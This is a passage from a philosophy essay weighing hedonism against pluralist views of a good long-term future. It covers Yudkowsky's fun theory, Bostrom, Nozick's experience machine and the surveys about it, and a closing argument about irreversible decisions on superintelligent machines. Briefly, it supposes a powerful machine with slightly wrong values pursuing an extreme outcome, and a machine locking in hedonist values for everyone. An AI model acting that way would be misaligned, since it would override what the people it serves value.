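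Human boredom is also hard to specify. *In Praise of Boredom* notes that people do not usually get bored with breathing, although it is repetitive. A designer would have to specify which repetitions matter, or a machine might play the same symphony forever, changing one note each time, and count every performance as new. Yudkowsky ranks sympathy, boredom and consciousness among the values that would be worst to lose. A hedonist agrees with him about consciousness, since pleasure requires it. Hedonism is therefore also fragile, because losing consciousness would leave a future with nothing that hedonists value, but it does not require boredom.

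### What Yudkowsky wants instead

Yudkowsky calls his positive account fun theory. According to the *Fun Theory* entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where he published many of his essays, the aim is to preserve curiosity and love of learning in a future where greatly enhanced minds might otherwise run out of challenges. *31 Laws of Fun* condenses the theory into advice for imagining a world that people would like to live in.

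Yudkowsky's first law is to picture an ordinary day after someone has got used to utopia. A tired peasant would be glad to hear of a heaven with golden streets and no work, but might not be enjoying it two months after arriving. Suppose that machines do all the work and people play computer games instead. Games also take effort, so somebody writes a program to help with the difficult parts, and then somebody else makes the games easier. Eventually the players are just staring at a victory screen. Yudkowsky concludes that technology should remove drudgery to make room for better challenges.

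He does not value struggle above relieving other people's suffering. If someone had spent twenty years looking for a cure for cancer and an alien offered her one for thirty dollars, he thinks she should buy it, because the cure matters for the patients' sake. But a civilisation also needs pursuits that remain worthwhile after it has solved such problems.

Yudkowsky also wants actions to have lasting consequences. He thinks one great video game after another does not make a life story if nothing carries over between them. He also thinks people should plan their own futures under stable rules that are the same for everyone. He would keep vastly superior minds out of human affairs, because most people dislike being unnecessary.

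Close ties to other people would remain part of life. Other minds are among the most complicated things people deal with, and sympathy makes dealing with them different from operating a machine. Yudkowsky thinks an artificially perfect partner would make life easier but poorer. He would rather reduce the mismatch between what men and women want to a level that people can resolve, and leave them to resolve it.

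Yudkowsky is closer to Pearce on pain than one might expect. An unskilled torturer can cause more pain in thirty seconds than a skilled lover can cause pleasure in thirty minutes, and Yudkowsky would like to correct this imbalance. People might still blister a hand on a stove, but a moment's inattention would not put anyone in a wheelchair for life. He also considers abolishing pain altogether. He says that fiction cannot take that path, but does not decide whether the real world should. He is more cautious than Pearce about altering people's minds, though. He would first see what changing their surroundings could achieve, and then prefer small changes to the mind over large ones.

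Hedonists could follow most of Yudkowsky's advice, because many of his laws reject a utopia on the grounds that living in it would not be much fun. They disagree with him about cases where someone enjoys an experience that isn't real. Yudkowsky thinks a good race needs real effort, a real chance of losing and someone who experiences it, while for a hedonist it is enough that the runner feels as if she is racing.

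### Aliens who offer to abolish suffering

Yudkowsky's *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) is a science-fiction story about this disagreement. A human ship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters eat most of their own children, who are conscious and suffer, and consider this morally right. The Super Happy People have ended their own suffering and have far better technology than humans. They want to stop the Babyeaters, and they are also horrified that humans let their children feel pain.

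The Super Happy People propose that all three species change. The Babyeaters would eat only young that were not yet conscious. Humans would give up pain and embarrassment, and would start eating such young too. The Super Happy People would take on some human and Babyeater values, including art and humour. The human captain accepts.

Readers argued about the bargain in the comments on *Three Worlds Decide*, the chapter in which he does so. One thought it absurdly one-sided, because people care much more about their identity than about total utility. Another suggested that humans could be born with pain switched off and choose later whether to switch it on. This answers the aliens' complaint that children have not consented to suffer. It would satisfy a pluralist who mainly wants freedom, but not one who thinks people need some pain to grow up well.

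Yudkowsky wrote two endings, and in one of them the aliens change humanity. In the other, which he called the True Ending, the crew destroys an inhabited star system to cut the aliens off from the rest of humanity, and many people cannot escape in time. All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, a page on a wiki about fiction, reports that readers very commonly preferred the ending he meant as the worse one. This preference is weak evidence for hedonism, since that ending also spares the people in the star system, but it suggests that many readers did not think losing pain would be worse than mass death.

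The story is also hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the fragility claim. The aliens did not inherit their values from humans, yet the crew cares about the Babyeaters' children, and the Super Happy People are recognisably kind. Yudkowsky partly allows for this when he says that humans might want to befriend a species that evolved sympathy, boredom and consciousness independently.

### Bostrom's longer list of goods

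Bostrom is a pluralist who gives pleasure more weight. He wants people to become posthuman mainly because humans may know only a small part of what is valuable. He suspects that unenhanced humans are missing whole ways of thinking and feeling, just as chimpanzees cannot appreciate philosophy.

Bostrom uses an idea from the American philosopher David Lewis to explain how something could be good for people who cannot yet imagine it. Something is a value for you, in Lewis's sense, if you would want to want it once you knew exactly what it was like and were thinking as clearly as possible. Music could therefore be a value for someone who had never heard it and had no wish for it. This test does not rule out uniform bliss, because people fully acquainted with bliss might want to want it, but it also allows them to want other things.

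Bostrom would also oppose painlessly replacing everyone alive with similar people, because it would involve involuntary deaths. He wants existing people to have the chance to become posthuman, if they choose to, and opposes imposing one standard of improvement on everybody.

In Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* (2010), a possible future person asks today's humans to make lives like hers possible. They must first protect their bodies from ageing and disease, then enlarge their minds and raise their well-being. She calls pleasure a "magic ingredient" in everything in utopia. She says it is urgent both to remove misery and to make possible the joys that humans cannot yet feel. She also warns people to be careful about redesigning emotions, because emotions have natural functions.

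The future person insists that she does not just have more of what people have now. Her memories of a very long life connect with one another, and some ideas can form only from that much experience. A mind that kept repeating its best moment could not have them. But she also feels bliss beyond anything in human life, so readers cannot tell how much of the letter's appeal comes from the ideas and how much from the bliss.

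In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom considers a "solved world" in which machines do everything better than people can. This would affect leisure as well as jobs. If a pill kept people fit and machines could raise children better than parents can, exercise and much of parenting would lose their practical point.

Bostrom thinks several goods would remain. Pleasure could increase enormously. People could still have rich experiences, such as understanding something difficult or contemplating beauty, and do things for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree to get a ball into a hole using only clubs. Other purposes would come from social ties and traditions. For example, a machine cannot write a song for you if your friend wants one that you wrote yourself.

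Bostrom puts pleasure first among these goods and warns against dismissing it as shallow. He thinks a life of immense enjoyment would have much in its favour even if it had little purpose. This view fits better with adding the values of different goods than with multiplying them, so Bostrom can reject hedonism without thinking that a future lacking one of them must be worthless.

### Critics who defend human limits

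Philosophers outside the movement tend to object to Bostrom's utopia as well as Pearce's. In *Posthuman Bliss?* (2021), the American philosopher Susan Levin argues that transhumanists misunderstand the mind. They hope to increase intelligence and good moods while reducing unpleasant emotions, as though engineers could adjust each one separately. Levin draws on psychology and neuroscience to argue that thought and emotion depend on each other. If she is right, someone who could no longer feel fear or grief might also be worse at judging danger and loss. She defends an ideal of human flourishing, influenced by ancient Greek ethics, in which people develop good character within human limits.

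Part of her case is empirical. Pearce would have a good answer to that part if people with permanently high moods judged danger and loss as well as anyone else.

Benjamin Ross objects to the transhumanist ambition itself. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* (2020), he uses existentialist and Buddhist thought to argue that limits are essential to the meaning of being human. In his dissertation, *Transhumanism* (2019), he discusses Pearce at length and accuses him of playing God by deciding, from a limited human perspective, that everyone would benefit from losing the ability to suffer.

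Ross also doubts that anyone who underwent the change would survive to enjoy it. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus refuses the nymph Calypso's offer of immortality. Ross follows the philosopher Martha Nussbaum in suggesting that an immortal Odysseus would be a different person, because mortality has defined him. Ross thinks suffering has similarly defined Pearce, so removing it would be equivalent to suicide.

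The comparison with suicide is hard to accept. A woman who recovers after thirty years of depression has lost something that shaped her life, but her family would not mourn her as dead. The argument also does not apply to children born with Pearce's new genes, because they would have no earlier self to lose. Ross's argument is stronger for adults who lose the capacity to suffer altogether. Bostrom himself thinks that removing capacities threatens a person's identity more than adding them.

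Ross also accuses Pearce of nihilism. He argues that Pearce must deny that human beings have any essential qualities, since otherwise abolishing suffering might destroy one of them. Drawing on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, he adds that people who recognise nothing essential will look for value only in private experience, which cannot give a life consistency or seriousness. But Pearce can deny that suffering is essential to humans and still believe that some things matter, since he thinks agony matters to any creature that feels it.

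Ross also reports an argument by the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama that courage and compassion depend on confronting suffering. Fukuyama may be right about how people acquire these virtues, but that would not make suffering desirable, just as firefighters' courage does not make fires desirable. The philosopher Adam Riggio, whom Ross also cites, fears that people who always felt good would have no reason to improve and would remain "the same old jerk". Pearce could answer that behaving badly might still feel worse than behaving well.

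Ross finds a more troubling picture in Friedrich Nietzsche's "last human", who lives longest, claims to have invented happiness and no longer wants anything greater than himself. Ross sees this figure in Pearce's posthumans and in Bostrom's description of someone celebrating a joyful 170th birthday. Bostrom's character only weakly resembles the last human, since she is still learning and can share thoughts that no human could have.

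Yudkowsky would reject much of this criticism. He wants people to become more intelligent, and he would not keep cancer just so that people could struggle against it. He objects to Stock's pill because it gives people the feeling of a discovery without the discovery. Ross would object to a posthuman life without suffering or death even if it were full of real discoveries.

### How small a difference is enough?

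Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about risks from AI, also criticizes the fragility claim. He cites the researcher Katja Grace, who points out that removing boredom, consciousness or contact with reality is a very specific kind of change, so it doesn't follow that every small change would be equally disastrous. But Yudkowsky sometimes suggests something close to that conclusion. He imagines an exact description of worthwhile happiness that takes up 1,000 bytes of computer memory. If the description began to mutate, he says, the value produced by a machine that followed it would fall rapidly.

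Carlsmith thinks the closest thing to a formal argument for this is a principle called extremal Goodhart, which says that two standards can agree about ordinary cases and disagree about extreme ones. A child may like the sweeter of two puddings better, but a machine that searched every possible food for the sweetest would serve her pure sweetener, which she wouldn't like. A powerful machine with slightly wrong values might likewise find an outcome that scored extremely well by its own standard and no better than chance by the right one.

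Yudkowsky's argument also applies to people. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with a future that repeated the best experience for ever, or one in which people had wonderful experiences without any contact with reality. If they still thought so after reflection, the argument would imply that they were little better than a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips. Hedonists could face the same problem with one another if they had slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure. A person's values may also change when she reads a book or falls in love, so by this reasoning she should not trust her future self either.

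A defender of fragility can reply that human values would become similar enough if people reflected carefully. Carlsmith considers this a convenient hypothesis that still needs a defence. He still thinks that many other people, given enormous power, would create a future much better than one full of paperclips.

If Carlsmith is right about that, a future can differ considerably from someone's ideal and still be good. Pluralists can then say that endlessly repeating one blissful moment leaves out much of what matters, without saying that such a future would be worth almost nothing. This position is more plausible, but it gives them less reason to treat a hedonist future as a catastrophe.

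### The hedonist reply

Hedonists deny that such a future would leave out anything valuable in itself. In a Qualia Computing commentary on Bostrom's letter, a co-founder of a research institute that studies consciousness accuses fun theory of a "severe delusion" about where value comes from. When a woman enjoys talking to a friend, the friend is the object of her experience, and the delight is how the experience feels. The co-founder places the value in the feeling and says that Yudkowsky places it in the object. This is not quite fair to Yudkowsky, who thinks both are necessary.

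On the hedonist account, people value variety, challenge and love for the feelings they bring. Challenge absorbs people's attention, and love makes them feel secure. People learn to seek these things and come to think of them as good in themselves. This would explain why lists of such goods so often consist of things people enjoy.

But explaining how people came to value something does not show that they are wrong to value it. A boy may start reading to please his teacher and later love books for their own sake. Nor does the explanation count against Yudkowsky's refusal of the pill, because he had already accepted that the pill might feel better than research.

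The hedonist reply is most convincing about novelty, because people who picture a repeated pleasure tend to picture tiring of it too. It is much harder to accept about love. Suppose someone painlessly kills a woman's husband and replaces him with a mindless copy that behaves just as affectionately. She never finds out, and her life is as pleasant as before. A hedonist can regret the pleasure her husband lost, but has to say her own life is no worse.

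## Is felt experience the only thing that matters?

A hedonist can admit that it sounds wrong to say the woman's life is no worse when a mindless copy replaces her husband. The hedonist can still argue that people have better evidence that pleasure is good than that anything else is, and that they should distrust their reaction to the copy. Critics often answer with a thought experiment about a machine that supplies perfect experiences. Philosophers long treated this thought experiment as close to a refutation of hedonism, but surveys since 2010 have made that conclusion much less certain.

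### Pleasure as the one value people can check

The philosopher Neil Sinhababu (2015), in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, starts from how much people disagree about morality.

1. People have always disagreed deeply about right and wrong, even about whether genocide is permissible.
2. When two people contradict each other, at least one is mistaken, so the usual ways of forming moral beliefs must produce a great many errors.
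3. Nobody should keep a belief that comes only from an unreliable process.
4. People can reliably tell what their own experiences are like by looking inward, which philosophers call phenomenal introspection.
5. Introspection shows that pleasure is good.
6. No other reliable process shows that anything else is good.
7. Pleasure is therefore probably the only good thing.

The fourth premise is plausible for ordinary features of experience. Someone who hears a sound can tell how loud it seems, and someone who looks at a lemon can tell that her experience of yellow is bright. Sinhababu thinks she can tell just as directly that a pleasant experience is good. He also denies that this makes its goodness a matter of opinion. Sinhababu (2024) explains that an experience is subjective in the sense that it is inside a mind, but that its features do not depend on anyone's attitude towards it.

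He defends the sixth premise by going through the alternatives. Moral intuitions, whether they come from reason or emotion, are what people disagree about in the first place. Philosophers often adjust their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit, but they begin with the same doubtful intuitions. Analysing concepts is more reliable but yields too little. It might establish that murder is wrongful killing, but not which killings are wrongful.

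Sinhababu's *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* adds an evolutionary reason for doubt. People who valued allies and children left more descendants, whether or not friendship and family are good in themselves, so we would probably believe in these values even if the beliefs were false. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer used a similar idea in their 2014 book *The Point of View of the Universe*. They trust a moral intuition only if it seems self-evident after careful reflection, other careful thinkers agree, and neither evolution nor culture offers a good explanation of why people would have it anyway.

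Even if every premise is true, the argument gives people a reason to doubt other values, not to deny them. Losing the evidence that friendship is good in itself is different from gaining evidence that it isn't. Someone deciding what to do with a galaxy might therefore sensibly keep some friendship in it, in case friendship is good in itself.

Evolution also shaped pleasure. Sugar tastes good because it gave our ancestors energy. A hedonist can reply that this explains why sugar causes pleasure, but not why pleasure is good, and that she can check that pleasure is good by feeling it. Her case therefore depends heavily on the fifth premise.

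### What introspection can show

*Against meta-ethical hedonism* (Carlsmith, 2022) disputes the claim that pleasure must be good because it seems good. Hedonists defend this claim by arguing that feelings are as they seem. For example, a woman who seems to see a red apple may be wrong about the apple, but she can hardly be wrong that her experience is of red.

When hedonists call pleasure good, they are also saying that people have reason to produce it. Carlsmith considers the possibility that pleasure's value is something beyond the pleasure itself, in which case a person could feel pleasure without being in direct contact with its value. The hedonist could instead say that goodness is just the pleasant feeling. A critic could accept this definition and still ask why anyone should fill the universe with that feeling.

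Lukas Gloor, who doubts that there are objective moral truths, makes a related objection. He thinks people use "pleasure is good" to mean two things. The first is that pleasure is unobjectionable, other things being equal, and that people often come to want it, which hardly anyone would dispute. The second is that people should try to get as much pleasure as possible, so that more is always better and anyone who doesn't care about some pleasure is making a mistake. Looking inward at a pleasant feeling may support the first claim, but it cannot establish the second, because the second is about how to treat pleasure in every situation.

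If only his own life were at stake, Gloor would rather have a short, easy life than work hard to gain a happy one lasting millions of years. He works hard for other people and for the relationships he already has, so laziness doesn't explain this preference. He also doesn't think that pleasure feels different to him than it does to hedonists. He concludes that people may choose hedonism as their own aim but have not shown that it is true for everyone.

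He also objects that Sinhababu assumes there are objective moral facts. Without them, moral disagreement doesn't mean that somebody is mistaken. Careful people also disagree about pleasure. Knutsson examined his own experiences and found none he would rate above neutral. If disagreement discredits other moral beliefs, a hedonist has to explain why it doesn't discredit the belief that pleasure is good.

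She might answer that Gloor is wrong about his future, as people are when they put off going to the dentist. People's mistakes in arithmetic do not cast doubt on arithmetic. But mathematicians can show people where they went wrong, while a hedonist who relies on introspection can only ask Gloor to introspect again.

Introspection is more convincing about suffering. If a machine simulated torture so well that its victims were in unbearable pain, it would hardly matter that the torturer was not real. The pain would be terrible even for an animal that had no plans for it to frustrate. Felt experience seems to explain most of what is bad here, and hedonists argue by symmetry that it also explains what is good in a happy life. They add that a world containing only rocks and tables would have no value.

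The example of an empty world gives hedonists little support, because pluralists such as Yudkowsky agree that nothing has value unless somebody experiences it. The symmetry between good and bad lives is also open to question. Constant agony alone can make a life terrible, but it doesn't follow that one thing is enough to make a life good.

### Nozick's machine

In 1974 the American philosopher Robert Nozick asked readers to imagine a machine that could give a person any experience they wanted. While the person floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their head, neuropsychologists would stimulate their brain to make the person feel they were writing a great novel or making a friend.

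The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes a clearer version of the thought experiment that Nozick published in 1989. You decide once, for the rest of your life, and then forget choosing. You can include uncertainty, so that success will still surprise you. The machines come from friendly and trustworthy beings in another galaxy, and everyone else may use one, so you don't need to stay outside to help other people.

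Nozick expected most people to refuse and suggested three reasons. They want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. They also want to be a certain kind of person, but someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. Finally, the machine confines its users to a world that people have designed.

The argument against hedonism has three premises.

1. If only felt experience mattered to people, they would have no reason to refuse a machine that offered better experiences.
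2. The machine offers better experiences.
3. People have reason to refuse it.

If all three are true, something other than felt experience matters. The evidence for the third premise is that readers refuse, but a popular preference might be mistaken. Most people also value wealth, and someone who doesn't isn't wrong for that reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore recommends reading the argument as an inference to the best explanation, which is that so many people care about reality because it is good for them. A better explanation of their refusals would undermine this argument.

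Nozick's question is only about what is good for the person who enters the experience machine. A hedonistic utilitarian might stay outside if she could do some good for others there. So if someone refuses to enter because her children need her, her refusal is not evidence against hedonism.

Gloor describes a case in which you choose for other people. Two lovers lost each other eleven years ago and promised to keep searching. Each searched for ten years, then concluded that the other must be dead. They are now a few kilometres apart in queues for experience machines, where each will soon enjoy a reunion with a simulated partner. You can tell each of them that the other is alive, or let them go in. A hedonist has reason to say nothing if the simulated reunions will be sooner and more pleasant. Many people would want to tell them, and Gloor thinks that doing so is at least defensible.

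### People who are already inside

Status quo bias, which Pearce blames for opposition to his plan, can affect even trivial choices. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, by the philosopher Dan Weijers (2013), describes an experiment in which students were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar. They could swap at no cost, but only about 10% did. In another study, about 60% of electricity customers preferred whichever combination of price and reliability was labelled as the one they already had, and only 6% preferred the other group's. Anyone who enters Nozick's machine gives up her entire life, so the same bias might explain why people refuse.

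In 2010 Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the choice. He asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine that they had been living in an experience machine and could now leave. He varied what he told them about the lives they would have outside.

| Life outside the machine | Wanted to leave |
|---|---|
| No information | 54% |
| A prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| A multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

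If people cared about reality above everything else, most should have left in all three cases. De Brigard told The Chronicle of Higher Education that people value the life they are used to, even if it is virtual. He still holds a similar view in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025), where he adds that people may be avoiding risk and points to users of the online world Second Life who find meaning in simulated experiences.

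But status quo bias cannot explain why more than half of the students who knew nothing about the outside world chose to go there, since staying would have kept everything familiar. The groups also had only about 24 students each, so a result of 54% is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about a third to three quarters.

People may also have good reasons to stay in a simulation. In a version by Weijers, you discover at a conference that your life is a simulation, and you briefly visit reality. Nearly all your friends and family are missing. Your father is there, but after a few conversations you realise that he isn't the man you know as Dad. Weijers found that far more people chose the machine in this story than in Nozick's. Some may have chosen it for their families rather than for comfort or familiarity, which wouldn't be irrational even though those families were simulated.

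For a fairer test, Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, surveyed first-year marketing and philosophy students, each of whom read one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 students who read Nozick's own scenario, 66 (84%) preferred reality. About a third of those 66 gave reasons that Nozick had ruled out, such as a fear that the machine would not work properly.

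In the scenario that Weijers considered least biased, a stranger called Boris has spent half his life in a machine without knowing it, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened there. He must now choose permanently between life in the machine and life outside it, and he will forget that he chose. Roughly 80 students had to say which was best for Boris himself, and 55% recommended the machine.

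Weijers also tested scenarios between these two, which give some idea of what caused the change. Support for the machine rose by about 16 percentage points when he reduced distractions such as worries about malfunction. It rose by another 12 when students chose for a stranger instead of themselves, and by a further 12 when the stranger had already divided his life between the machine and reality. The last step had a similar effect in an earlier run in 2011, when support rose from 48% of 93 students to 60% of 124.

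In the most direct test, status quo bias therefore accounts for about 12 points of a total change of about 40. The bias might explain more, because people are probably less attached to a stranger's present life than to their own. But it doesn't explain why about 45% of students thought reality was better for Boris, even though the machine was much more enjoyable and he was equally used to both. Weijers concluded that his scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories that count only mental states.

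Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) wondered whether the machine itself put people off. They found that 29% would accept a short version of Nozick's offer, while 53% would take a pill that provided pleasant experiences and 89% would take one that improved their general functioning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that an experience pill makes the world feel better without replacing it, so people who take it lose feelings that suit their situation but not contact with reality.

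That makes the pill a poor substitute for Nozick's machine but a reasonable comparison for Pearce's plan, in which our blissful descendants would have real friends and make real discoveries. The difference between 29% and 53% suggests that some people who reject the machine don't object to feeling much better in the world they live in.

### Choosing reality when it costs nothing

Another possible explanation for Boris's choice is that people think reality is good for him but a great deal of extra pleasure is better. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) calls this view pleasure-weighted non-hedonism. It would also explain why De Brigard's students were much more willing to leave the machine for Monaco than for prison.

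To separate this view from hedonism, Rowland made the two lives equally long and equally happy. He surveyed 81 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and 73 said Boris should choose the real life. Seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

This result is not decisive, because the survey did not let people answer that both lives are equally good. Someone who leans strongly towards hedonism could still choose reality. Suppose she is 95% sure that only pleasure matters. Choosing reality takes no pleasure away from Boris, and there is a 5% chance that it gives him something else of value, so she has good reason to choose it. In *Freebie Problem*, Weijers and Nicholls (2018) raise this difficulty for comparisons between equally pleasant lives.

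Rowland has a partial answer, because he asked people to explain their choices. Only one of the 73 said that it made no difference, and most said that reality matters in itself. It would be odd for so many to say this if they chose reality only because they lost no pleasure by doing so. But the result does not show how much pleasure they would give up for reality, and Weijers's survey suggests that many people would give up only a limited amount.

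De Lazari-Radek and Singer suspect that moral admiration also affects these comparisons. Unlike a woman who writes a great novel in the machine, a woman who really writes one gives something to her readers, so people may admire her life more and conclude that it was better for her. This worry is reasonable for the novelist but less so for Boris, since Rowland told people to ignore the effects on everyone else.

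Philosophers are less willing to enter the machine than most of these groups are. Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers around the world for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 77% of the 1,642 who answered the question about the machine would not enter it, 13% would, and the rest gave another answer. When asked about well-being, about half favoured an objective list, about a fifth favoured desire satisfaction, and little more than a tenth favoured hedonism or another view on which only experience counts.

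The machine question was about what philosophers would do, so some may have refused for their families' sake. Training also doesn't seem to protect them from the errors that students make. In Löhr's (2018) *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had imagined the scenario incorrectly, compared with 39% of other people. Philosophers were only slightly more consistent across different versions of the scenario. Their opposition is still evidence that hedonism faces serious objections, but it would be circular to use the machine to refute hedonism and then cite philosophers' reactions to the machine as independent support.

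Kelly Inglis (2021) asked about a future much closer to hedonium. Every sentient being would be connected to a machine that produced constant pleasure, like a permanent heroin high, with no simulated world. Only 5.3% of her participants, at a Chinese university, thought this was a good future to aim for. People may have pictured boredom or addiction, though the machine would cause neither. Even so, hedonists could not expect much support for a future described this way.

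### Wanting and liking

Some hedonists say that people who refuse the machine are still pursuing pleasure without realising it. This is again psychological hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing anyone wants for its own sake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its defenders can distinguish basic desires from desires for things because of what a person expects them to bring. A student may want knowledge, for example, but only because she expects to enjoy having it.

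The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has found that the brain partly separates wanting something from liking it. Wanting, in his sense, is a pull towards a reward, while liking is the pleasure of having it. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do, so researchers can use these reactions as signs of liking. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine will not seek food and may starve beside it, but they still lick their lips if someone puts sugar in their mouths. Mice with unusually high dopamine work harder for sweet food without showing more signs that they like it. Similarly, an addict may crave a drug more and more while enjoying it less.

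In 2011 Muehlhauser used this research to argue against the claim that people want only pleasure. If a brain can want a reward more without liking it more, the strength of a desire is not simply a measure of the pleasure it brings. Wanting and liking usually go together, which makes it easy to conclude that people were after only the pleasure.

Berridge's findings don't completely refute psychological hedonism. The addict might expect a pleasure that never comes. Wanting in Berridge's sense is also more like an urge than a considered decision, and the claim about basic desires might be true of decisions. But the psychological hedonist now needs evidence that people make every such decision because they expect pleasure, and it isn't enough to show that people usually enjoy what they want.

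People can also have pleasure without wanting more of it. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future* learned to reach intense physical pleasure through meditation. After about ten minutes the pleasure bored him, although it was no less intense, and he felt like doing something less pleasant.

None of this counts against hedonism as a theory of value. If wanting and liking can occur separately, a hedonist can say that only liking is valuable, and that the meditator is better off while the pleasure lasts. The findings are harder for desire theorists, who have to explain whether satisfying a craving is good for an addict who gets no pleasure from it. Hedonists do have to measure pleasure carefully, because a rat that keeps pressing a lever for brain stimulation may want the stimulation more than it likes it.

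### Happy lives and a butterfly's sip

The forum post is about the future, and its anonymous author argues that maximising pleasure seems attractive only because, for now, pleasure is part of a life. The only things that we know of that feel it are people and animals, which remember, make plans and form relationships. Anyone who wants more pleasure in the world therefore has to make life better for creatures like these. This is why longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, tend to speak of "happy lives" and "pleasure" as though they were the same goal.

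Technology could produce the joy of an event without its consequences. Suppose engineers simulate a man who is about to propose to his girlfriend, let him hear her say yes, then return him to the beginning and repeat the scene forever. This would produce a great deal of joy, probably with far less computation than simulating every relationship from the start. But her answer would never lead to a marriage or anything else.

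Friendship might also take too much computing power. The author compares this with *World of Warcraft*, an online game that slows down when many players gather in one place. A hundred players who are far apart each need only a connection to the server. If they all meet, the game also has to track how the players in each of 4,950 pairs affect each other. Simulated people who knew each other would need to represent one another's minds, while a castaway alone on an island would need to represent only trees and rocks.

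Suppose a sociable mind feels 10 units of pleasure and uses 5 units of computing, while a castaway feels 6 and uses 1. With 100 units of computing, engineers could run 20 sociable minds, for a total pleasure of 200, or 100 castaways, for a total of 600. A total hedonistic utilitarian would have to choose the castaways, although each is less happy.

In the author's most extreme example, the pleasure that takes the fewest resources to produce is that of an excitable butterfly sipping nectar from a marigold. The best universe by hedonist standards would then contain only that moment, repeated an astronomical number of times. The author thinks it would be wrong to make such a universe.

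If you would reject the butterflies supposing that they were possible, you do not think that pleasure is all that matters, even if they could never exist. Similarly, an economist who says that GDP is all that matters, but admits that it would not be worth maximising if it stopped reflecting people's welfare, evidently cares about welfare and uses GDP to measure it. Perhaps the butterflies are impossible because only a creature with memories and plans can be conscious, or because, as Pearce believes, digital computers cannot feel anything. The author also doubts that these limits would rule out such a future, because advanced engineers could probably produce strange pleasures in living tissue too.

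The inference is sound if rejecting the butterflies means judging that their universe would be worse. Nobody can consistently hold both that total pleasure is the only measure of value and that an outcome with more pleasure is worse. It doesn't matter whether the outcome will ever happen, because a theory of value has to give the right answer in imaginary cases too.

But regret is not always such a judgement. A woman can cry when she sells her childhood home and still think she was right to sell it. A hedonist might feel sad that there would be no more people, yet believe the butterflies were better. Or the hedonist might not really have accepted the assumption that so many tiny moments add up to more pleasure than human lives could provide.

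She might also accept that pleasure is the only good but object to judging outcomes by total pleasure, as a hedonist who cares about average pleasure does. Another hedonist might think that pleasure matters because it is good for someone, so moments that belong to no lasting individual have no value. In the comments, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell raises a similar distinction between the view that happiness matters fundamentally and people are places where it occurs, and the view that people matter fundamentally and happiness matters because it makes their lives go better.

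The post's author accepts that requiring pleasure to be part of a life would avoid the problem, but asks why a life should be necessary. If the reason is that memory, plans or relationships matter, pleasure is no longer the only good. The requirement may also exclude the pleasures of some animals, which most utilitarians want to count. Valuing satisfied preferences instead of pleasure would not help much either. Engineers could create minds with simple preferences and no wish to keep existing, then satisfy those preferences and switch the minds off.

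### The hedonist who accepts the butterflies

A consistent hedonist can agree that her theory recommends the butterflies but deny that this is a reason to abandon it. The author considers this view possible but "pretty absurd".

The loop is easier to understand from the man's point of view. When his girlfriend says yes, his joy is complete even though he doesn't know what the following years will bring. If that moment is good once, an identical second one would seem to be good too. He never gets bored, because each time feels like the first. An observer might find the repetition dreadful, but the man is unaware of it.

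She can also ask critics to imagine the opposite universe, full of butterflies that exist for a moment and burn in agony. No butterfly has a life that goes badly, since none has a life in the ordinary sense. Yet most people would think it monstrous to create such a universe. If brief, disconnected agonies can be terrible, it is hard to see why joys of the same kind should be worth nothing.

This is a good answer to anyone who says the happy butterflies have no value, but it doesn't show that they are better than a civilisation of happy people. A critic can accept that each sip adds something and still think that no number of sips would make up for the loss of everything else. The hedonist will say the critic is failing to imagine large numbers, but the critic can reply that the sips leave something out, and that adding more of them doesn't supply it.

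A hedonist who accepts the butterflies also has to stop describing the best future as one of friendship and discovery, unless she can show that these are the most efficient way to produce pleasure. One hedonist who commented on the post thinks they might be. He counts all valuable mental states as pleasure. He expects the best ones to be rich experiences in large, connected minds, as in Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia*, because a mind's happiness may grow faster than the computing power it uses.

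If, for example, a mind with c units of computing feels c^1.5 units of pleasure, then 100 small minds with 1 unit of computing each feel 100 units of pleasure in total, while one large mind with 100 units of computing feels 1,000. On this assumption, engineers should build large minds and not butterflies. But nobody knows whether pleasure grows this way, and even if it does, the best large mind might be alone and repeat a single thought. A hedonist would then have to prefer that mind to the connected ones the commenter hopes for.

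## Could hedonists decide the long-run future for everyone?

A hedonist harms nobody by writing that she would prefer one ecstatic mind to a civilisation of friends, but her critics worry about what would happen if she, or a machine with her values, had the power to make that choice for everyone. Their worry rests on four premises.

1. Nobody will be able to reverse some of the decisions people make about superintelligent machines.
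2. Very few people may make those decisions, or they may leave them to a machine.
3. Some of those people or machines may be hedonists.
4. If they act on hedonism, the future will lose most of what other people value.

A few hedonists might therefore permanently deprive everyone else of most of what they hope for, but only if all four conditions hold. If there is a 50% chance of an irreversible decision, a 40% chance that a small group makes it, a 5% chance that hedonists control the group and an 80% chance that acting on their theory causes the loss, the combined probability is 0.8%. These figures are invented, but most people would take seriously even a 0.8% risk of losing most of the future's value.

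One could also replace hedonists in the third premise with almost any other minority, such as religious zealots or the followers of a dictator. Hedonists deserve special concern only if they are unusually likely to be in control or would do unusual damage.

### How values could become permanent

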